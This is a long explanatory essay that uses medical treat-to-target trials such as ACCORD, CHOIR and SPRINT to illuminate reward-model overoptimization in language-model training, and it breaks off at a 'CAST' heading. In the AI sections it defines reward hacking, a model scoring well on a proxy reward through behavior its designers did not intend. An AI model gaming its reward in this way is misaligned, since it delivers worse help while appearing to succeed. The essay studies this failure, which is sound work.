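# What aggressive treat-to-target trials teach about optimizing intermediate goals in AI

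## What is treating to a target, and what corresponds to it in training an AI?

Treating to a target is a way of managing long-term illness in which a doctor chooses a target value for a measurable quantity, such as blood glucose, blood pressure or hemoglobin, and adjusts treatment step by step until the patient reaches it. This gives doctors quick feedback, because a blood test takes a day, while effects on the outcomes patients care about, such as survival and eyesight, take years to appear. The method works only if changing the measurement also improves those outcomes, and in some large trials it did not. In ACCORD, a North American diabetes trial, more patients died in the group whose doctors aimed for the lower glucose level.

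AI developers also have few direct measurements of what they want to improve. Nobody can compute how much a chatbot's answer helps the person who asked, so developers train the system to raise a score that serves as a proxy for helpfulness. Past some point, a higher score can go with worse answers. Medicine has decades of evidence from randomized trials on what happens when doctors treat patients aggressively to improve a proxy. How much of that evidence applies to AI depends on which parts of a trial correspond to which parts of a training run.

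### One patient and her insulin

An invented patient, a woman of sixty with type 2 diabetes, already takes tablets for it. Her HbA1c, the share of her hemoglobin with glucose attached, is 9%. Red blood cells live for months, so HbA1c reflects average glucose over roughly the past two to three months. In the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), 9% corresponds to an average of about 212 mg/dL and 7% to about 154, and the goal for many adults is below 7%. Her doctor adds an insulin injection at bedtime, checks her pre-breakfast glucose readings, and raises the dose by a few units whenever they are still too high. Some months later her HbA1c is 6.9%, and the doctor leaves the dose unchanged.

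HbA1c is the marker here, a bodily quantity that doctors measure and treat in the hope of improving health. The outcome is what the patient ultimately cares about, such as her eyesight, her feet and her survival. The official American glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a clinical outcome as describing how a person feels, functions or survives, which a biomarker by definition does not. A marker becomes a surrogate when someone uses it in place of the outcome to judge whether a treatment works. Yudkin, Lipska and Montori (2011), in *The idolatry of the surrogate*, complained that surrogates largely drive diabetes care, with HbA1c standing in for blindness and amputation. They pointed to glucose-lowering tablets that reduced HbA1c but raised the risk of cardiovascular events.

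Three things are easy to confuse: the value a doctor aims at (the target), the amount of treatment used to reach it (the force), and the value the patient actually reaches (the achieved level). *The treat-to-target trial* (2003) put 756 overweight people through much the same routine as the invented patient for 24 weeks, with one of two kinds of insulin. The target was a fasting glucose of 100 mg/dL or less. The force was the insulin, which doctors raised by a simple rule. The achieved level averaged 117 with one insulin and 120 with the other, both above the target. HbA1c still averaged just under 7%, and about 60% of patients got to 7% or below. Only 33% on one insulin and 27% on the other got there without a recorded episode of low glucose at night, which HbA1c does not measure.

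Two patients can both be at 6.9% on very different doses. When more patients die in a strict-target group, all three quantities differ from the comparison group, so the deaths alone do not show which difference caused them.

### What a trial can establish

In a randomized trial, investigators randomly assign patients to the strict target or the loose one. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on the search for surrogates, argues that randomization balances every characteristic of the patients on average, including those nobody has thought to measure, so investigators can attribute a difference in deaths to the treatment. They then analyze all patients in their assigned groups, even those who quit their insulin or never came near the target. Excluding those patients would leave the strict group with its most responsive members and undo the randomization.

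Investigators usually report deaths as a hazard ratio, the rate of death in one group divided by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1.20 means that patients under the strict target died at a rate 20% higher than the other group. The ratio is reported with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would produce one that contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. An interval from 0.95 to 1.50 includes both lower and higher death rates, so the trial would leave open whether the strict target prevents deaths or causes them.

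However, these trials randomly assign the target, not the level each patient achieves, and people who reach a good level may have been healthier to begin with. A marker's ability to predict who will do well is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that changing the marker will help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Among women who received drugs before surgery, those whose tumor had disappeared had a much lower rate of relapse and similar events than the rest (hazard ratio 0.44, interval 0.39 to 0.51). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of women whose tumor disappeared explained about 3% of the variation in how well it prevented those events. Another surrogate did far better on the same test. In one type of early breast cancer, a treatment's effect on disease-free survival explained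 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival.

### Two routes from treatment to outcome

A treatment can reach the outcome through the marker or around it:

total effect on the outcome = (change in the marker × effect of the marker on the outcome) + effect of the treatment by other routes

This is the basic decomposition in mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among its pathways. In *Mediation Analysis*, VanderWeele (2016) calls the product the indirect effect and the remainder the direct effect, which includes everything that does not pass through the marker. A harmful remainder consists of side effects of the means.

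Some invented figures show how a drug's harms can outweigh the benefit of lowering HbA1c. Suppose each extra point of HbA1c causes 10 more deaths per 1,000 patients over the length of a trial, and strict treatment lowers HbA1c by 1 point. That prevents 10 deaths per 1,000. But if the drug also kills 19 per 1,000 in other ways, perhaps by damaging the heart, strict treatment leads to 9 more deaths per 1,000 overall, even though lowering HbA1c helped as the doctors hoped.

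The investigators observe only the 9, and quite different worlds produce it:

| Invented case | Deaths per 1,000 through the marker | Deaths per 1,000 by other routes | Net | Same target with a harmless drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good marker, toxic drug | −10 | +19 | +9 | saves 10 |
| Irrelevant marker, toxic drug | 0 | +9 | +9 | changes nothing |
| Harmful level, harmless drug | +9 | 0 | +9 | still costs 9 |

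A doctor in the situation described in the top row would want a safer drug, but in the bottom row a safer drug would not help, and the doctor would have to abandon the target.

The terms of the formula contain two more causes of harm. One is heterogeneity, which means that patients respond differently to the same treatment, so a net figure of 9 can combine gains in one group with large losses in another. The other is measurement error, the gap between the marker's recorded and true values. For instance, anemia or a recent blood transfusion can distort HbA1c.

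Splitting the total effect is harder than the arithmetic suggests. VanderWeele warns that investigators randomize the treatment but typically not the intermediate variable. He describes a trial of talking therapy for depression in which the treated group had fewer symptoms after three months and also took more antidepressants, so the therapy might have worked only by increasing antidepressant use. A regression on both variables wrongly implies that antidepressants deepen depression, almost certainly because the people taking them had worse troubles in their lives. The simple sum also assumes that the treatment's other effects do not depend on the level reached. That assumption fails if an extra unit of insulin is more dangerous at an HbA1c of 6% than at 8%. For such cases VanderWeele adds an interaction term, which attributes some of the harm to the combination of drug and level.

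In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must capture a treatment's whole effect on the outcome, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). In the formula, this means the effect through other routes must be zero. Drugs rarely meet this condition, and the usual test today is the one in the breast cancer example, whether changes in the surrogate predict changes in the outcome across many trials. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces a 1996 diagram by Fleming and DeMets that shows how surrogates can fail. It includes the two failures that matter most here: the surrogate lies outside the causal path of the disease, or the treatment acts by mechanisms unrelated to the disease. A surrogate can also fail because the disease has several causal paths and the treatment affects only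 the one that runs through the surrogate, or because the surrogate is insensitive to the treatment's effect.

### The same parts in an AI

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible answers and produces text accordingly. The outcome its user wants is real help. To get a measurable stand-in for that outcome, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score, called the proxy reward, and developers train the language model to raise it.

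Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied two common ways of raising the reward model's score. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates n answers to the same question, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one.

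Either way, developers want to know how much optimization pressure they have applied. They usually measure it by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the model's outputs have moved from those of its starting model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If the old model gave some answer one time in a hundred and the new one gives it every time, the divergence on that question is log 100, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues' paper gives an exact formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only about 10.

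*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the whole procedure as making the average proxy reward as high as possible while keeping the KL divergence within a budget K. If training goes too far, the proxy reward keeps rising while performance on the real goal gets worse, which is called overoptimization. A related term, reward hacking, means scoring well on the proxy through behavior the designers did not intend.

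The proxy reward corresponds closely to the marker, the reward model to the laboratory test, and the score at the end of training to the marker level achieved.

The comparison is looser when KL divergence stands for the force of treatment. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the real goal and to start damaging it. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the goal, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods. Dose is a bit like this, since 20 units of insulin and 20 milligrams of a tablet are not the same amount of treatment. KL divergence is also partly a result of training, since it measures how far the model has moved rather than how much work went into moving it.

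The match is weakest for the target. Doctors aim for a value or a range and stop there, and overshooting counts as failure. For most adults who wear a continuous glucose sensor, the American Diabetes Association recommends spending more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL and less than 4% below 70, and it advises doctors to reduce or change treatment when there are too many low readings. Training usually has no such number. A higher proxy reward always counts as better, and training stops when the model reaches its KL budget or a developer decides to stop. The budget works like a cap on the dose, because it applies whatever score the model has reached. Aouad and colleagues conclude that this cap should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A trial of strict against loose glucose control therefore looks more like a comparison of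 two KL budgets than of two target scores.

### Goodhart's law

People in both fields cite Goodhart's law when a proxy measure fails. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes." The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the adage covers.

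In the regressional kind, choosing whatever scores highest also chooses whatever error happened to push the score up. This is the counterpart of measurement error. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in the proxy is real. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the true goal still rises with the proxy, only more slowly, so something else must be at work when it falls. (A doctor can do worse than that, since insulin for a falsely high reading lowers a glucose that was fine.)

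In the extremal kind, optimizing the measure pushes the system into a range where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In medicine, a marker may matter for survival over one range but not below it. A reward model has the same problem if it has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and then has to score extremely long ones.

In the causal kind, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises students' scores by altering their grades without teaching them anything. The medical counterpart is lowering a marker that does not itself cause death. In the adversarial kind, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. This kind has no counterpart in a patient's body, because organs such as the pancreas have no goals.

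The four kinds on the list do not cover everything that can go wrong in a trial. Side effects of the treatment are closest to the causal kind, but a toxic drug can kill patients even when improving the marker brings its full expected benefit, as in the invented case with 10 lives saved and 19 lost. None of the four covers heterogeneity among patients either, because each describes one measure and one goal, while a trial has thousands of patients.

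## In which trials did a more aggressive target raise mortality, and in which did it help?

More patients died under the strict target in one of three large glucose trials from 2008 and 2009, in a trial of hemoglobin in dialysis patients, and in several intensive care trials. Fewer died under the strict target in some trials of blood pressure, cholesterol and HIV. The glucose trial, ACCORD, is the best-known failure, and many of the disputes about the other trials also apply to it.

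### ACCORD

Before ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), doctors had reason to expect that lower glucose would save lives. In observational studies of people with diabetes, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths (Gerstein, Miller et al., *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, 2008). Guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for some patients, but nobody had tested that advice in a sufficiently large randomized trial focused on heart disease.

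The investigators enrolled 10,251 people at 77 clinical centers in the United States and Canada. The average patient was 62, the median HbA1c was 8.1%, and 35% had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Half the patients got a target below 6.0%, which is normal for someone without diabetes, and half got a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could prescribe any marketed glucose-lowering drug to either group. They saw the strict group monthly at first and then every two months, and the standard group every four months. They changed a drug or dose 4.4 times a year in the strict group, compared with 2.0 times in the standard group.

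The strict group's median HbA1c fell to 6.7% within four months and to 6.4% by one year, then stayed there. Most patients in the strict group therefore missed their target, and about three quarters were at 6.1% or higher at one year. The standard group's median settled at 7.5%.

Over an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients died in the strict group and 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), or one extra death for every 95 patients treated to the strict target. If the earlier association between HbA1c and death had been causal, the 1.1-point gap between the groups should have reduced deaths by roughly an eighth.

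The primary outcome, the measure by which the investigators had planned to judge the trial, was the first nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. It occurred in 352 patients under the strict target and 371 under the standard one (0.90, interval 0.78 to 1.04). Patients in the strict group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks (0.76, interval 0.62 to 0.92), but more of them died of cardiovascular causes (1.35, interval 1.04 to 1.76). Because the primary outcome combined these results, it looked mildly encouraging on its own despite the additional deaths.

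An independent committee of ten reviewed the accumulating results about every six months. On January 8, 2008, after monitoring the deaths for several months, it recommended ending the strict treatment, and the sponsor agreed. The patients were told on February 5 and the public a day later, 17 months before the scheduled end. Gerstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in low-glucose episodes, weight gain and particular drugs, including rosiglitazone, a suspected heart risk, but did not find one.

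Doctors then moved the strict group to the standard target, and its median HbA1c rose to 7.2%. Five years after the start, 7.6% of the original strict group and 6.4% of the standard group had died, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, and the hazard ratio for the whole period was 1.19 (interval 1.03 to 1.38). *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) followed 8,601 of the participants for a median of 8.8 years from randomization and no longer found a clear difference in deaths from any cause. Cardiovascular deaths were still more common in the former strict group (hazard ratio 1.20, interval 1.03 to 1.39). The drift in the ratio for all deaths back towards 1 after the strict treatment stopped could mean that the harm was real but temporary, or that the early excess of deaths was partly luck.

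### The other glucose trials

The higher mortality in ACCORD is hard to explain by glucose level alone, because ADVANCE reached almost the same level without an increase in deaths. *Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (ADVANCE Collaborative Group, 2008) reports on 11,140 patients in 20 countries, who were assigned either to an HbA1c target of 6.5% or less or to the target in their local guidelines. Strict treatment began with gliclazide, and doctors added other drugs as needed. By the end, HbA1c averaged 6.5% in the strict group and 7.3% in the standard group. After a median of five years, 8.9% of the strict group and 9.6% of the standard group had died (hazard ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.06). Strict treatment reduced new or worsening kidney disease by 21%, but more patients had severe episodes of low glucose (2.7% against 1.5%).

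The two trials differed in many ways besides the result. ADVANCE patients started at an average HbA1c of 7.5%, so they had less far to go, and their doctors used different combinations of drugs. ADVANCE also looked separately at patients whose starting level resembled ACCORD's and did not find harm in them either.

The Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) was much smaller, with 1,791 patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled. The strict group reached an HbA1c of 6.9% and the standard group 8.4%, the widest gap of the three trials. *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio for death of 1.07, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.42. That interval runs from about a fifth fewer deaths to two fifths more, and it includes ACCORD's estimate. At 15 years the ratio was 1.02, according to MDedge's *The VADT at 15 years*.

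Investigators from the three trials combined their results with the first five years of the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), an older trial in newly diagnosed patients. Across 27,049 patients and 1,864 deaths, the hazard ratio for death was 1.04 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20). Heart attacks fell by 15%. A larger analysis of 13 trials and 34,533 patients also found no significant effect on deaths, as Giorgino, Leonardini and Laviola report in *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2013).

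The pooled figure is a fair answer to the question of what strict glucose control did to mortality on average in these trials, which is very little. It is a poorer guide to any one of them. The investigators estimated that almost half of the variation in the trials' death ratios reflected real differences between trials, though with only four trials they could not rule out chance. For cardiovascular deaths the disagreement was too large to put down to chance easily. A simple comparison of the ACCORD and ADVANCE ratios for all deaths gives a P value of about 0.02, meaning that chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in 50 if the true effects were equal. (That comparison picks out two contrasting trials after the fact, which makes it look stronger than it is.)

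Strict glucose control did lower mortality in UKPDS, but the benefit was slow to appear. After ten years of treatment, strict control had reduced damage to small blood vessels without clearly preventing heart attacks or strokes. The investigators followed the patients for another ten years, during which the two groups' glucose levels soon converged. *Clinical implications of cardiovascular outcome trials in type 2 diabetes* reports that by then the strict group had 13% fewer deaths and 15% fewer heart attacks. A trial that ended at 3.5 years, as ACCORD's strict treatment did, would have missed this benefit. The ACCORD patients were also older and sicker, so they might not have gained as much even with more time.

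### Hemoglobin in kidney disease

Kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Damaged kidneys release too little, so the patient becomes anemic. Synthetic versions such as epoetin and darbepoetin correct this, and they greatly reduced the need for blood transfusions after they arrived in the 1980s. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2016) reports that doctors skipped randomized trials at first because they thought it unnecessary, and even unethical, to leave a comparison group anemic. Observational studies showed better outcomes in patients with higher hemoglobin, so raising it to normal levels seemed natural.

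The Normal Hematocrit trial (1998) compared hematocrit targets of 42%, a normal value, and 30% in 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. Hematocrit is the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, and is about three times the hemoglobin level in grams per deciliter. Patients in the 42% group needed about three times as much epoetin as before the trial, according to Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease*. The investigators stopped the trial early over safety concerns. After a median follow-up of 14 months, 183 patients had died in the 42% group and 150 in the 30% group.

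The 1998 paper presented the difference as statistically insignificant. It gave a risk ratio of 1.3 for death or a first nonfatal heart attack, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.9. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared that paper with the trial report filed with the US Food and Drug Administration in 1996. The paper did not mention that its interval was about a 99.9% interval, widened to allow for repeated looks at the data. The ordinary 95% interval was 1.06 to 1.56. The paper also left out the risk ratio for death alone, which was 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54) in the filed report. It credited the higher target with better physical function, but based that claim on the hemoglobin levels patients had achieved. When Coyne compared the groups as randomized, physical function had not improved.

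Widening a confidence interval to account for repeated looks at the data is legitimate, and a careful reader might prefer the wider interval. Readers in 1998 could not choose, because they did not know which interval they had. By 2009, eight more trials had tested normal targets in kidney disease. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) pooled them with this trial and found more deaths and more clotting events under the higher targets.

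CHOIR (Correction of Hemoglobin and Outcomes in Renal Insufficiency) enrolled patients with kidney disease who were not yet on dialysis. As Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006) report in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, the trial assigned 1,432 of them to a hemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 grams per deciliter. The high-target group averaged only 12.6, on almost twice the weekly epoetin dose of the low-target group. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for heart failure, against 97 in the low-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

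The hazard ratio for death alone was 1.48, but there were only 52 deaths in the high group and 36 in the low group, and the confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 2.27. More patients in CHOIR's high group also had a history of high blood pressure and bypass surgery, and 38% of all participants left before the trial ended without having had a counted event. The data are also consistent with an excess risk half as large. Singh and colleagues could not separate the effect of the dose from that of the hemoglobin level, and later investigators reanalyzed the trial to try to do so.

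CREATE, a smaller European trial published at the same time, assigned 603 patients to a normal or slightly low hemoglobin target. The normal-target group had 58 cardiovascular events and the lower-target group had 47, a difference well within chance. Patients with the normal target felt better but reached dialysis sooner, as Teehan and Benz (2011) describe in *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*.

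TREAT (Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events with Aranesp Therapy, 2009) was the largest of these trials, with 4,038 patients who had diabetes, kidney disease and anemia. The investigators gave half of them darbepoetin to reach a hemoglobin of about 13. The others received a placebo, plus darbepoetin if their hemoglobin fell below 9, and 46% needed at least one rescue dose. Median hemoglobin was 12.5 in the treated group and 10.6 in the placebo group.

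Death or a cardiovascular event was about equally common in both groups (1.05, interval 0.94 to 1.17), and so was death alone (412 against 395 patients). Strokes nearly doubled with darbepoetin, from 2.6% of patients to 5.0% (1.92, interval 1.38 to 2.68), or about one extra stroke for every 42 people treated. Blood pressure was similar in the two groups, so it did not obviously explain the increase. Darbepoetin also reduced the share of patients who needed a transfusion from 24.5% to 14.8%. A patient who has a low risk of stroke and strongly wants to avoid transfusions might reasonably accept that trade-off.

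After these trials, British guidelines lowered their target hemoglobin range to 10–12 grams per deciliter. *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* (Mikhail, Brown and colleagues, 2017) kept that range. Birnie and colleagues found that the share of British dialysis patients above 12 fell from 36% in early 2005 to 22% at the end of 2013. Doctors did change their practice, but it took them about fifteen years from the first trial.

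### Intensive care

In intensive care, doctors adjust treatment over hours, and deaths are common enough for a trial of a few hundred patients to detect a large effect.

Survivors of critical illness tend to have hearts that pump more blood and deliver more oxygen to their tissues. In the early 1990s many doctors tried to raise other patients to the survivors' values. Hayes and colleagues (1994) first gave fluids to 109 critically ill patients. Nine reached the trial's three goals on fluids alone, and all nine survived. The other 100 were randomly assigned to treatment or control. Treatment patients got dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart beat harder, until they reached the goals, one of which was oxygen delivery above 600 milliliters a minute per square meter of body surface. Control patients got dobutamine only if their heart's output was very low.

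Oxygen delivery rose in the treatment group, but the patients' oxygen use did not differ from that of the controls. In the treatment group, 54% died in the hospital, compared with 34% of the controls. The 95% interval for that 20-point difference ran from 0.9 to 39.1 points, so the true harm could have been very small or very large. The nine patients who reached the goals without dobutamine were probably healthier to begin with, so their survival was poor evidence that pushing other patients to the same levels would help.

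López and colleagues (2004) tested a drug for septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse. Part of the collapse comes from nitric oxide, a gas the body makes that relaxes blood vessels. The drug, 546C88, blocks the enzymes that make nitric oxide, and in an earlier, smaller trial it had reversed shock faster than placebo. They gave the drug or a placebo to 797 patients on top of the usual care and adjusted the infusion to keep blood pressure up. Within 28 days, 259 of 439 patients on the drug had died (59%), compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%). Those counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 3 to 17 percentage points. The trial tested a way of reaching a target more than the target itself, because doctors wanted an adequate pressure in both groups and only the drug differed.

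OPTPRESS, a Japanese trial published in 2025, compared mean arterial pressure targets of 80–85 mm Hg and 65–70 mm Hg in 518 patients aged 65 or over with septic shock. Doctors had thought that older people's organs might need more pressure to get enough blood, because many older people have long-standing high blood pressure. After 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group, a difference of 10.7 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 18.9). NICE-SUGAR, a much larger trial of strict glucose control in intensive care, also had more deaths in its strict group.

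### Where pushing harder helped

SPRINT (Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial, 2015) enrolled 9,361 people with high blood pressure and an increased risk of heart disease but without diabetes. The investigators aimed for a systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, below 120 mm Hg in one group and below 140 in the other. After a year the averages were 121 and 136. In the strict group 155 people died, compared with 210 in the other (hazard ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.60 to 0.90). Heart attacks, strokes and related events were also a quarter less common in the strict group. Patients in that group had more fainting, dangerously low blood pressure and acute kidney injury, but for the patients in this trial the benefit was larger than these harms.

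ACCORD also assigned 4,733 of its patients to the same two blood pressure targets as SPRINT, and the two groups averaged 119 and 133. Giorgino and colleagues report that the lower target led to fewer strokes (one prevented for every 89 people treated for five years) and more serious side effects, with no clear reduction in deaths. The hazard ratio for death was 1.07 (0.85 to 1.35). ACCORD's patients had diabetes and SPRINT's did not, and the trials differed in many other ways, including size. Medicine has not shown that a target below 120 saves lives in general.

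Treating cholesterol towards a target reduced mortality compared with placebo in the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S, 1994). Investigators gave simvastatin or a placebo to 4,444 people with heart disease and doubled the simvastatin dose for those whose total cholesterol stayed above 5.2 millimoles per liter, about 200 mg/dL. LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, fell by 35% on the drug. After a median of 5.4 years, 182 people had died on simvastatin and 256 on placebo (relative risk 0.70, interval 0.58 to 0.85). Because the comparison group took a placebo instead of being treated to a looser target, 4S could not establish how low the target should be.

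In HIV treatment, doctors aim to make viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, undetectable. The drugs have side effects, and in the early 2000s it seemed plausible that patients would do better with breaks. The SMART trial (Strategies for Management of Antiretroviral Therapy, 2006) assigned 5,472 people either to continuous suppression of the virus or to treatment only when their count of CD4 immune cells ran low. The first group was on drugs about 94% of the time and the second about a third of the time. Thirty people died under continuous suppression and 55 under the gentler strategy. The published hazard ratio for the gentler strategy was 1.8 (1.2 to 2.9), which is 0.56 when inverted to match the other trials. Patients who took breaks also had more of the heart, kidney and liver disease that the breaks might have prevented.

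Steno-2, a Danish diabetes trial, is harder to classify. The investigators treated glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol together, and over 13 years fewer patients died in the intensively treated group than in the comparison group. Yet only about 15% of the intensively treated patients reached the HbA1c target of below 6.5%, a share not clearly different from that in the comparison group. Giorgino and colleagues conclude that this makes glucose less important in explaining the result.

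### The trials side by side

The more aggressive group comes first in the table, so a ratio above 1 or a positive difference means more deaths in that group. All figures in the last two columns, including those for CHOIR and TREAT, are for deaths from any cause.

| Trial | Marker | Targets and levels reached | Deaths | Ratio or difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD, 2008 | HbA1c | Below 6.0% v. 7.0–7.9%; reached 6.4% v. 7.5% | 257 v. 203 | 1.22 (1.01–1.46) |
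| ADVANCE, 2008 | HbA1c | 6.5% or less v. local guidelines; reached 6.5% v. 7.3% | 8.9% v. 9.6% | 0.93 (0.83–1.06) |
| VADT, 2009 | HbA1c | 4.8–6.0% v. 8–9%; reached 6.9% v. 8.4% | 102 v. 95 | 1.07 (0.81–1.42) |
| Normal Hematocrit, 1998 | Hematocrit | 42% v. 30% | 183 v. 150 | 1.27 (1.04–1.54) |
| CHOIR, 2006 | Hemoglobin, g/dL | 13.5 v. 11.3; high group reached 12.6 | 52 v. 36 | 1.48 (0.97–2.27) |
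| TREAT, 2009 | Hemoglobin, g/dL | About 13 v. rescue below 9; reached 12.5 v. 10.6 | 412 v. 395 | 1.05 (0.92–1.21) |
| Hayes, 1994 | Oxygen delivery | Above 600 ml/min/m² v. no such goal | 54% v. 34% | +20 points (0.9 to 39.1) |
| López, 2004 | Mean arterial pressure | Similar aim in both groups; 546C88 v. placebo | 259 of 439 v. 174 of 358 | +10 points (3 to 17) |
| OPTPRESS, 2025 | Mean arterial pressure, mm Hg | 80–85 v. 65–70 | 39.3% v. 28.6% | +10.7 points (2.6 to 18.9) |
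| SPRINT, 2015 | Systolic pressure, mm Hg | Below 120 v. below 140; reached 121 v. 136 | 155 v. 210 | 0.73 (0.60–0.90) |
| ACCORD blood pressure, 2010 | Systolic pressure, mm Hg | Below 120 v. below 140; reached 119 v. 133 | 150 v. 144 | 1.07 (0.85–1.35) |
| 4S, 1994 | Cholesterol | Total below about 200 mg/dL v. placebo; LDL fell 35% on the drug | 182 v. 256 | 0.70 (0.58–0.85) |
| SMART, 2006 | HIV viral load | Continuous suppression v. treatment with breaks | 30 v. 55 | 0.56 (0.34–0.83) |

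### How much weight the results can bear

These trials aren't a random sample of trials of strict targets, so counting the rows of the table would give a poor estimate of how often aggressive targets kill. ACCORD is famous because its result was a shock, as was that of CAST, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Trials get less attention when they confirm what doctors already believed or when their results are inconclusive, with an interval such as 0.8 to 1.4. Selective reporting can also hide harm, as it did for more than a decade in the Normal Hematocrit trial. Coyne argues that doctors would have questioned the safety of epoetin earlier if the 1998 paper had included the death figures from the filed report.

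Stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate the effect that prompted the stop. Estimates fluctuate most when few events have occurred, and a committee is more likely to intervene when the effect looks larger than it is. ACCORD had 460 deaths in two equal groups, so the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√460, or 0.093. The ratio then has to reach about 1.20 before its 95% interval excludes 1. If the true ratio were 1.10 and the committee stopped the trial at 460 deaths because the interval had just excluded 1, the published ratio would be about 1.20 or higher, at least double the true excess. Real committees consider much more than one interval, but the bias is in the same direction. It also affects trials stopped for benefit, including SPRINT, which its sponsor stopped early.

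CHOIR's board, by contrast, recommended stopping because the chance of eventually showing a benefit had fallen below 5%. It also considered side effects and quality of life. The results had not crossed any of the statistical boundaries set in advance. This was a sensible reason to stop giving people the treatment, but it left the estimate of harm less certain than if the trial had run to its planned end.

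Repeated testing also weakens results near the usual threshold of P = 0.05. ACCORD's P value for deaths was 0.04, and Gerstein and colleagues did not adjust it for the committee's repeated reviews. They also ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups. If the treatment had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. According to Diabetes on the Net, the statistician John Lachin has argued that the extra deaths in ACCORD were due to chance. ACCORD's numbers alone cannot rule that out. But the committee was instructed from the start to monitor deaths, so this outcome was not chosen after the data came in.

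The lower ends of several intervals are very close to no effect: 1.01 in ACCORD, 1.03 for CHOIR's combined outcome, 1.04 in the Normal Hematocrit trial and 0.9 of a percentage point in Hayes's. A few more deaths in the comparison group would have changed how people describe any of these results. TREAT's finding on strokes is much more robust. The trial compared darbepoetin with a placebo in over 4,000 people and continued after CHOIR's results came out. Even the low end of its interval is a 38% increase.

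## Was the marker a cause of survival, and over what range?

A marker can predict death very well without affecting it, because one illness can change the marker and kill the patient by separate routes. A heart attack, for example, leaves a scar in the heart muscle. The scar can cause harmless extra heartbeats, and it can also cause the abnormal rhythms and heart failure that kill survivors. Doctors can learn about the scar by counting the extra beats, but a drug that removes the beats leaves the scar in place. The marker's effect on the outcome in the two-route formula is then zero.

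Patient records alone rarely show whether a marker causes death or only predicts it. Cardiologists learned this from trials of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and again from trials of drugs that raise HDL cholesterol.

### CAST

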